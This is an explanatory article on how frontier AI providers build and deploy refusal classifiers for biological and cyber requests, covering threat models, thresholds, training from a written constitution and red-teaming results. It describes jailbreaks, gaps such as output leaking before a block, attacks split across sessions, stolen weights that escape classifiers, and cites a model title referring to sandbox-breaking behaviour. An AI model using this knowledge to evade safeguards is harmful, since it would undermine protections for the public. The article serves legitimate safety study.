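# Refusal classifiers for biological and offensive-cyber requests to frontier AI models

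## What is a refusal classifier, and where does it sit?

A refusal classifier is an automated system that screens an AI model's requests and answers and stops answers that the provider's policy forbids. It is separate from the model that writes the answers (the guarded model) and is usually much smaller. It scores how likely a request, an answer, or the two together are to be harmful. If the score is high enough, the system withholds the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, run such classifiers alongside their strongest systems, particularly to screen for biology and chemistry that could be used in a weapon and for attacks on computer systems.

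Harmful requests are hard to identify because one general-purpose model serves vaccine researchers, people defending hospital networks and people planning to break into them, and their requests are sometimes much the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. (Fable 5 is a Claude model that the company released in June 2026.) The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. In software, defenders look for the same flaws to fix that attackers look for to exploit. Work that is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. Asking people why they want the answer doesn't settle much because, as Anthropic warns, capable attackers know about the overlap and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

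Providers are trying to prevent uplift, meaning help towards causing harm that a person could not have got from other available sources. Anthropic gave internet search engines as an example of such a source when it launched Fable 5. Providers aren't trying to keep the model silent on every dangerous subject, since an encyclopedia already covers most of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the design that Anthropic went on to use, argues that a novice gains significantly only if the answers are specific, cover the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way, and are reliable, since a novice can't check them.

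Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A filter that misses an occasional question still does a lot of good against such an attacker, but much less against one who needs only a little guidance. Anthropic concedes that its protection against the second kind of threat is weaker.

The provider also trains the guarded model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards, whether refusal training or classifiers. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden requests in a domain, so a novice with a long list of questions would need one. Sharma and colleagues say that it effectively converts the model into a version without any safeguards. Much of the purpose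 of classifiers is to make universal jailbreaks rare and hard to develop.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks for help with laboratory work on a dangerous virus. The request passes through roughly the following stages, though Anthropic and OpenAI arrange them differently.

The first step depends on the user's account. Both companies offer trusted access, in which they vet some users and give them a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also gives accounts it has assessed as higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The user in this example belongs to neither group and gets the default model.

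Next, a classifier can score the request before the guarded model writes anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that first assesses the request alone, then monitors the answer as the model writes it. If the request is blatantly harmful, the classifier can block it before the guarded model starts.

If the request passes, it reaches the guarded model, which may still refuse it because of its refusal training. That refusal comes from the model itself, not from a classifier.

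A jailbreak may still get the model to begin answering. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and chat products typically show the text as it appears, so a classifier has to work on an unfinished answer. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the text the first time a score exceeds the limit. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens and takes the request into account.

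OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released that September, describes a pause that OpenAI adds for higher-risk uses. When certain patterns appear in the guarded model's internal activity, the system holds back the text while a separate check runs. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks it. Otherwise the text resumes after a short delay.

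If no classifier flags the exchange, the user gets the complete answer, but the provider can still act afterwards. Later monitoring can be more accurate than real-time screening because nobody is waiting for the result, so the provider can use a larger classifier. It can also detect patterns of behaviour that no single message would reveal. OpenAI may send accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from closer monitoring to a ban.

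Anthropic has added a step in which the guarded model assesses its own conversation just after each response and gives it a priority for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this step flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A stronger classifier decided which conversations were potentially harmful, so the figures measure agreement between two automated systems, and harmful conversations that both missed don't count as errors.

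### Four outcomes at a checkpoint

At each of the real-time checkpoints, the system can do one of four things.

| Outcome | What the system does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Lets the request or answer through | The normal answer |
| Escalate | Hands the case to a slower, more accurate classifier | Nothing, or a short pause |
| Fall back | Sends the request to a less capable model | An answer from that model, with a notice |
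| Block | Withholds the answer or stops it partway | A refusal, or a text that breaks off |

A first classifier that uses little compute can flag many harmless messages if it escalates them to a second classifier instead of refusing them. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a second that used more compute. Refusing that much traffic would make a product nearly unusable, but the researchers had set the second classifier to flag only about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot exchanges, so it should have cleared nearly all the escalated cases. OpenAI uses a similar chain. A fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends messages on those topics to a "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained to place a response in a taxonomy of threats and to block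 the high-risk ones.

Anthropic usually handles flagged requests to Fable by falling back to a weaker model. Harmless questions that get flagged still receive a decent answer, while attackers only get help from a less capable model. This works only as long as the weaker model can't help an attacker much. For flagged biology questions, Anthropic has already changed the fallback model once, from Claude Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026 to the newer Opus 5 by August.

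### What "upstream" means here

Refusal classifiers act before the user receives the full answer. Some block requests before the model sees them. Others start only once the model is writing, and OpenAI's safety reasoner classifies the model's responses.

When a response appears on the screen as the model writes it, the system can block only the rest of it, since it can't take back words already shown. The safeguard also depends on the software around the classifier. During red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses), Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

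Refusal classifiers also all produce a verdict that is separate from the guarded model's own. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers because it wants the two to fail on different requests, so that someone who gets the model to comply still has to get past the classifier. The classifier is not always physically separate from the model. An activation probe is a small classifier whose only input is the guarded model's internal numerical states, but it has its own training and its own score, and the model can't override it by complying with the request.

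Anthropic's self-assessment step is a form of later review, not a refusal classifier, because the same model that held the conversation does the assessing, and does so after responding.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A refusal classifier acts on a request when its score is above a threshold that the provider picks. A false positive is a permitted request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden request that it lets through. The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which the classifier acts. In a hypothetical example, the classifier gives each of 10,000 requests a score between 0 and 1. The policy forbids 10 of these requests and permits the other 9,990, and the provider is choosing between two thresholds.

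| Threshold | Forbidden requests stopped | False negatives | False positives | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 200 | 2.09% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches two more forbidden requests and blocks 180 more permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two requests could have led to, which the classifier's statistics don't measure. Even at the higher threshold, 20 of the 27 flagged requests are permitted. The classifier wrongly flags only one permitted request in 500, but forbidden requests are so rare that the wrong flags still outnumber the correct ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a particular user meant harm.

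Providers facing this tradeoff have sometimes chosen to block a great deal. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A person who gets slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway.

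The width of the margin shows in the flag rates. The system of Cunningham and colleagues, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. Fable 5, with its much broader filters, launched with fallbacks in just under 5% of sessions. (A session can contain many exchanges, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in scope is real.)

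Besides raising the threshold, a provider can reduce false positives by retraining the classifier to give harmful and harmless requests more clearly different scores. This can avoid a matching rise in false negatives. Anthropic aimed for this in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. The company also checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for false negatives.

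### From general moderation to broad filters

Providers used classifiers for general content moderation before they built dedicated weapons filters, and they still do. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that each watch for one kind of abuse. If a user seems to be producing spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's response, and it stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases. Dedicated biological filters arrived in 2025. Sharma and colleagues published their method in January, and by May Anthropic was using classifiers of this type to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reported always-on monitors for suspicious biological activity on every product that offered its frontier models. The filters widened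 in 2026 as models became much better at hacking and at research biology. In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons queries was enough, and in June it launched Fable 5 with filters over cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. It has been narrowing them since then. After the August change to the biology filters, it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may ask this model to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). It still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts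 to break into a system), the writing of exploits and most biology research.

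## Which requests are the classifiers meant to stop?

A provider's list of restricted content starts from a threat model, which describes who might use the AI to cause serious harm, what they would try to do, and where they would get stuck without help. The restrictions focus on those points.

OpenAI describes how it did this for biology in the safety document for GPT-6 Astra. It developed three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to map the stages that lead to a weapon. Subject-matter experts identified the hardest stages, and OpenAI considered how these might differ between, say, a lone attacker and a state programme. It keeps the scenarios private because they could help an attacker. Like Anthropic, it expects an attacker to need help many times, in this case tailored troubleshooting at several stages. The content it restricts is mostly practical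 help of this kind. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

For cyberattacks, the worst cases OpenAI considers are a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. Users without special access can't get help with large-scale automated searches for software flaws, or with chaining exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). Smaller requests are harder to deal with because a user can split an attack into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. A list of forbidden requests won't catch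 such an attack, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk over whole operations and campaigns.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. With one exception, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos ones. The cases are therefore good evidence that attackers exist, but weaker evidence about what they could do with the best models.

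### The thresholds that bring in the filters

Filters are needed only once an AI is capable enough to help cause the harm described in a threat model. Companies therefore define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to particular safeguards.

GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. ASL-3 introduced the weapons classifiers. In the version that ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, a model needs ASL-3 safeguards once it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear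 weapons and deploy them. Anthropic reasoned that this could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 with four layers of protection, one of which is real-time classifiers on requests and answers.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 because it had come to think that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. As a result, "ASL-3" is now mainly a name for existing protections. The version that took effect in July has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, draws much the same line in biology between its High and Critical levels.

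| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use a known weapon | Classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses |
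| OpenAI, High (biology) | Help a novice who is pursuing a known pathogen | Refusals, blocks and bans covering a broad range of content |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology) | Help an expert who is pursuing a new pathogen | Still in preparation |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |

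The CB-2 definition covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team building one might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top programmes, but lack expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people worldwide have. Such a team would ask very different questions from a novice, so the CB-2 commitment is meant to cover more uses.

Anthropic widened its biology filters before it thought a model had reached CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. Anthropic was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models. One of its tests gave six teams 16 hours to design a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Every team had the model and someone skilled at using it. Three teams also had a specialist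 in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. This looks a lot like a model replacing rare expertise, although six teams is a small number. However, the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic still added the broad classifiers because it judged that the model could speed up a capable team's work on a new weapon.

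Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Trials like the rice exercise are slow to repeat, which is awkward when new models arrive every few months.

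OpenAI's thresholds in biology also rest on judgement. Astra scored below the provisional cut-offs on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. But three of the tests are new, and OpenAI says their cut-offs were difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The result in cybersecurity was clearer. OpenAI had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level in any domain.

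Anthropic rates cyber risk under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In September, it said that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released but fell in the framework's lower risk category. Fable 5.1 still has broad cyber filters. So in both biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic filters more than its thresholds require.

Companies define what their classifiers look for, and the law doesn't provide a more exact list. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to address the risks of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks from their most capable models. The code gives monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as one example of a suitable safeguard, but it doesn't require that method or specify which requests to block.

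### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should catch. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing or improving malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
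| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; responding to a break-in | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

According to Anthropic, the prohibited activities all offer far more to attackers than to defenders. Ransomware is an easy case. Evading detection and moving data out of a network are harder, because defenders regularly do both, for instance to check whether their own alarms go off. Anthropic acknowledges this but prohibits them anyway, because they could do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks. So the test also depends on the possible damage, and if that is bad enough, an activity is prohibited even if it has a real defensive use.

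The categories also depend on what the user wants done, as well as the subject. Anthropic prohibits help with debugging malware but counts working out what malware does (reverse-engineering it) as benign. A malware author and an analyst could submit the same file, so blocking every message that contains malicious code would stop some people who are trying to remove it. Some neighbouring offences, such as scams and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, fall outside the cyber classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some out-of-scope topics.

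Legitimate professionals lose the most from blocks on high-risk dual-use requests. Penetration testers break in, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to another because their job is to imitate an attacker. Anthropic says that whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier can't reliably determine either from a request, so Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block this category for all its users. Vetted defenders instead use Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted.

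Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories. Anthropic separates them by whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. If they could, blocking Fable would hardly slow an attacker and would stop defenders from finding and fixing the flaw. If only Fable could find it, a malicious user would gain something they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it just before then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it.

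The line therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. If every company reasons the same way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. That would be more worrying if finding flaws mostly helped attackers, but Anthropic cites the security community's long-standing view that it helps defenders more, because of responsible disclosure. The argument is much weaker for exploits, which are a step closer to an attack, and Anthropic blocks Fable from generating them automatically.

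The test is also hard to apply in real time, because a request to check code for flaws doesn't show how difficult the flaws are to find, or whether there are any. The later rule for Fable 5.1 is simpler. It lets users look for vulnerabilities in general, though Anthropic still redirected scans of compiled programs to its Opus models. Anthropic didn't explain this exception, but one plausible reason is that people checking their own software usually have the source code, while people studying someone else's often don't.

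### Why the biological restrictions grew

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave two reasons for extending its filters from a few weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry.

One concern was well-resourced attackers who want help with very risky biological research. Anthropic later pointed to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic worries that access to a frontier model could speed up such programmes.

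The other reason was that models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's example is a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for this task, yet Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models. This ability is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The result is more an early warning than proof that a model can design one, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

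OpenAI also saw a general-purpose model do much better than a specialised baseline on a similar test, also from Dyno Therapeutics. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, while a simple baseline built on a public protein model scored 0.288. Astra's score was below OpenAI's provisional cut-off of 0.600 for concern at the Critical level. On practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 48% on 156 written questions about experiments that had gone wrong, based on procedures that aren't available online. OpenAI's benchmark for a strong expert was 36%, the 80th percentile among 12 biologists with PhDs. OpenAI expects an attacker to need this kind of help repeatedly, though answering such questions isn't the same as fixing the experiment.

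Anthropic's two reasons matter most in combination. A novice who wants a known pathogen has to ask about much of the process, and some of those questions will probably look like weapons questions. An expert who wants a new pathogen already knows most of the process and might ask about only one difficult research problem, in the same words any researcher would use. Classifiers that look for weapons questions could catch the novice but miss the expert. To catch the expert, they have to cover the research itself, which is what nearly all legitimate users ask about.

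OpenAI's filters cover some of that research too, even though the company sets Astra's biology safeguards at the level of the novice with a known pathogen. It restricts dual-use laboratory help because novices would need it as well. The company is still working out the threat model for the expert with a new pathogen. A two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped it settle on the bottlenecks to watch, such as coming up with ideas, designing something new and automating laboratory work.

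Fable 5's filters were broad partly because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and a filter over nearly all of biology was faster to build than a precise one. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it narrowed the filters, which unblocked many health and classroom questions, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

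Any filter also offers only limited protection against the attackers who prompted the change. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone with a stolen copy could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't believe that such states are currently prioritising this, and it still judges that the filters significantly reduce the risk. But the case for broad filters is stronger as a defence against well-funded groups that can't steal a model than against the most capable governments.

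### Intent and permission

Reading a request more carefully won't always show whether it should be stopped. A developer of a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen, and so does someone who wants to release it. Both might ask why a culture is failing, and the correct answer would be the same. They differ in what they plan to do with the result, which may not appear anywhere in the conversation. The snake-venom research behind captopril is a slightly different case. The early requests in a project like that would show someone trying to isolate a dangerous toxin, and even a genuine medical purpose might be impossible to verify from the text.

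Attackers can also invent a medical purpose, which pushes providers towards judging requests by the help sought and the harm it could do, and using account checks to establish who is asking.

Those checks can establish more in cybersecurity than in biology. The owner of a computer system can give someone permission to attack it, which turns what would be a crime into a security test. This makes a large difference in OpenAI's figures, where Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with its standard safeguards and 92% with those for verified defenders. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent to a pandemic on behalf of everyone else. Vetting can establish that a laboratory has a legitimate project and is accountable for it, which makes misuse less likely but leaves the material just as dangerous. In both fields, OpenAI withholds the highest-risk kinds of help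 even from vetted users.

Cybersecurity probably also has more everyday legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, though this judgement is based on the kinds of work involved, not a count of requests. Routine software work such as debugging, managing servers and reading logs shares code and vocabulary with attacks. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Biology gets plenty of everyday requests too, but many are about symptoms, test results or homework, which are easier to distinguish from laboratory work. The difficult biological requests come mostly from professional researchers, who are fewer in number but often need answers to the questions that would most help an expert attacker.

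## How is a classifier trained from a written policy?

Once a provider has decided which requests to stop, it needs a classifier to apply that decision to a huge number of conversations. Anthropic's current practice grew from a method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. They wrote the policy in ordinary language, had a language model produce examples of what the policy allows and forbids, and trained classifiers on the examples. This avoids most of the work of collecting real conversations and paying people to label them. Real requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare, and the labels go out of date when the policy changes.

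### From rules to examples

The written policy, called a classifier constitution, contains a harmful list and a harmless list. The paper prints one about chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and evading the controls on buying them. The harmless list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, cooking, common medicines and very general information about chemical weapons. It also includes making a fake ID and writing a computer virus, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons and shouldn't flag everything that sounds bad.

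The harmless list also helps catch harmful requests. Adding examples from it improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, even though the researchers already had a separate pool of harmless conversations. This makes sense because they set thresholds by first capping the number of false positives. A classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to stay under the cap, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

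The researchers turned the lists into training data using a helpful-only model, a language model trained to help with any request. It wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Such models still sometimes refuse, so a second model filtered out refusals that could otherwise have been labelled as harmful answers.

The researchers then created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps its label because the meaning stays the same. The variety makes the classifier less likely to treat one language or tone as the sign of a harmful request. More kinds of rewriting, more data and larger classifiers generally improved robustness.

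For an early prototype, the researchers also had a language model invent new attacks. Many of these attacks drew answers that didn't address the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only the attacks that worked and balanced them with general questions about dangerous subjects, which together made up less than 2% of the training data. They dropped this source from a later version because the supposedly harmless questions were so close to the forbidden ones that they made the labels unclear.

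The last ingredient was the pool of ordinary harmless requests. Outside contractors supplied it, so Anthropic didn't have to use its customers' conversations.

The classifiers are language models that the researchers fine-tune (train further on one task). For the later version, they started from a small Claude model that had learned to predict text but hadn't yet had refusal training. Models that had already had refusal training made worse classifiers, probably because they had learned a different standard of what is harmful from the one in the constitution.

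The input classifier receives the request in a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation is harmful. Its score is based on how likely the model is to complete the sentence with "harmful" rather than "not harmful", or equivalent wording. This method uses the model's existing ability to predict text, and it worked better than adding a new scoring layer.

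### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier has a harder task. Users see the answer as the guarded model writes it, so the classifier has to score unfinished text. But the training labels describe complete answers, and a harmful answer can begin with the same words as a harmless one.

Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to guess early, with a new estimate of the complete answer's harmfulness at every token. The training procedure compares each estimate with the label of the complete answer and adds up the errors:

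total error = λ × (error in predicting the text) + (sum of the errors in the harmfulness estimates at every token)

The first part continues to train the classifier to predict text, which discourages it from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets how much this part counts. The second part measures errors with cross-entropy, which becomes very large when the classifier is confident and wrong.

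The researchers also had to decide which number to use as the estimate. The obvious choice is the score at the current token. In use, though, the highest score so far is what matters, because the system stops the answer the first time a score crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2. The answer ends at the second token, and the reassuring 0.2 comes too late. Training on the highest score would match this, but each correction would then adjust only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. So they blended the two:

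estimate = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Once it reaches 1, a single spike in the score early in a harmless answer adds to the error at every later token, so the classifier learns to raise its score only when there is good evidence of harm.

The output classifier can still stop an answer too late. The researchers took 10,000 attacks and cut off each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), a language model judged that the part the user would already have seen was harmful. These cases are in addition to the roughly 3% of attacks that the system failed to block at all.

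This output classifier reads only the answer, unlike the one in the 2026 successor system of Cunningham and colleagues.

### Choosing the thresholds

The researchers set the two classifiers' thresholds together, trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within limits on false positives. They measured false positives on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for how often a model refuses requests it should answer. The classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. On single-message WildChat requests, the whole system's false-positive rate could be at most 5%.

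A company that set stricter or looser limits could get quite a different product from the same two classifiers, so any single figure for how many attacks a classifier stops may not hold under other limits.

### The prototype and the later version

The paper's best-known results come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Material on chemical weapons |
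| Model the classifiers started from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Test | About 183 active human red-teamers | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts |
| When an attack counts as successful | The answer has at least half the detail of an unguarded one | The answer covers at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded one |
| Result | No jailbreak answered all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
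| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. The researchers counted a participant as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks. Everyone had the same ten target questions about weapons, and participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered.

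To grade an answer, the researchers collected several answers to the same question from a helpful-only model and had a language model turn their common topics into a rubric. A red-teamer's answer earned a point for each topic it covered and succeeded if it scored at least half as many points as the average unguarded answer.

None of the 113 reports reached this standard on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful person succeeded on six across all their reports. The often-quoted "3,000 hours" is roughly the bottom of the researchers' range. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, though it relied partly on figures the participants gave, which may have been too high.

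The prototype's refusal rate makes this result much less impressive. A system that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic is much easier to defend against attackers, but nobody could sell it. Participants also needed only half the detail to get paid, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The result also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 did on the easiest.

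In other ways the test was generous to the attackers. For most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A novice could learn this only by trying the instructions. The rubric also counted the topics an answer covered rather than measuring its usefulness, and the researchers found that many high-scoring answers didn't contain enough to act on.

The paper makes a simple estimate of what this would mean for a real attacker, treating weapon-making as a series of steps that must all succeed. With an unguarded model, the attacker has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the prototype's classifiers, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer, and otherwise gets a partial one that works half the time. That lowers the chance of success to 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million,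 but over ten steps it falls only from 60% to 7%. The reduction depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that a failed step ends the project. A real attacker could often ask a follow-up question and try again. The researchers call the estimate illustrative, and it supports little beyond the general point that partial protection adds up over a long process.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The helpful-only model successfully answered about 16% of them. This is low, probably because many prompts had drifted from the original question. Refusal training reduced the success rate to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Classifiers retrained with the researchers' improved method did even better on the sample, while refusing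 about 1.74% of traffic, but the red-teamers hadn't designed their attacks for these newer classifiers.

The later version shows that the method can be practical. According to Anthropic's own summary, 86% of the machine-generated attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The researchers had thrown out attempts that failed even against a helpful-only model, so the 86% covers only attacks that had worked on such a model. They also built 5,681 attempts with methods kept out of the training data, to check that the classifiers hadn't just memorised the attacks. But a program combined all of these from existing pieces, so the test can't show how the classifiers would do against a person with days to think of something new.

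The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it wasn't statistically significant. People who work in chemistry would notice the classifiers much more. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, whose questions are much harder. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that a small classifier isn't capable enough to tell which advanced chemistry is dangerous.

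The researchers estimated from token counts and Anthropic's prices that the classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An average exchange in their sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all the extra cost came from processing input, which includes long documents and earlier messages.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a Claude model guarded by these classifiers. It set eight questions about chemical weapons, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all eight. Almost 14,000 people tried the demonstration. Anthropic's analysis focuses on the 339 who got past at least one question and who together spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt.

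Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it had to be changed for some questions and for parts of the last answer. The other two got answers to every question but had no single method that worked for all of them. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

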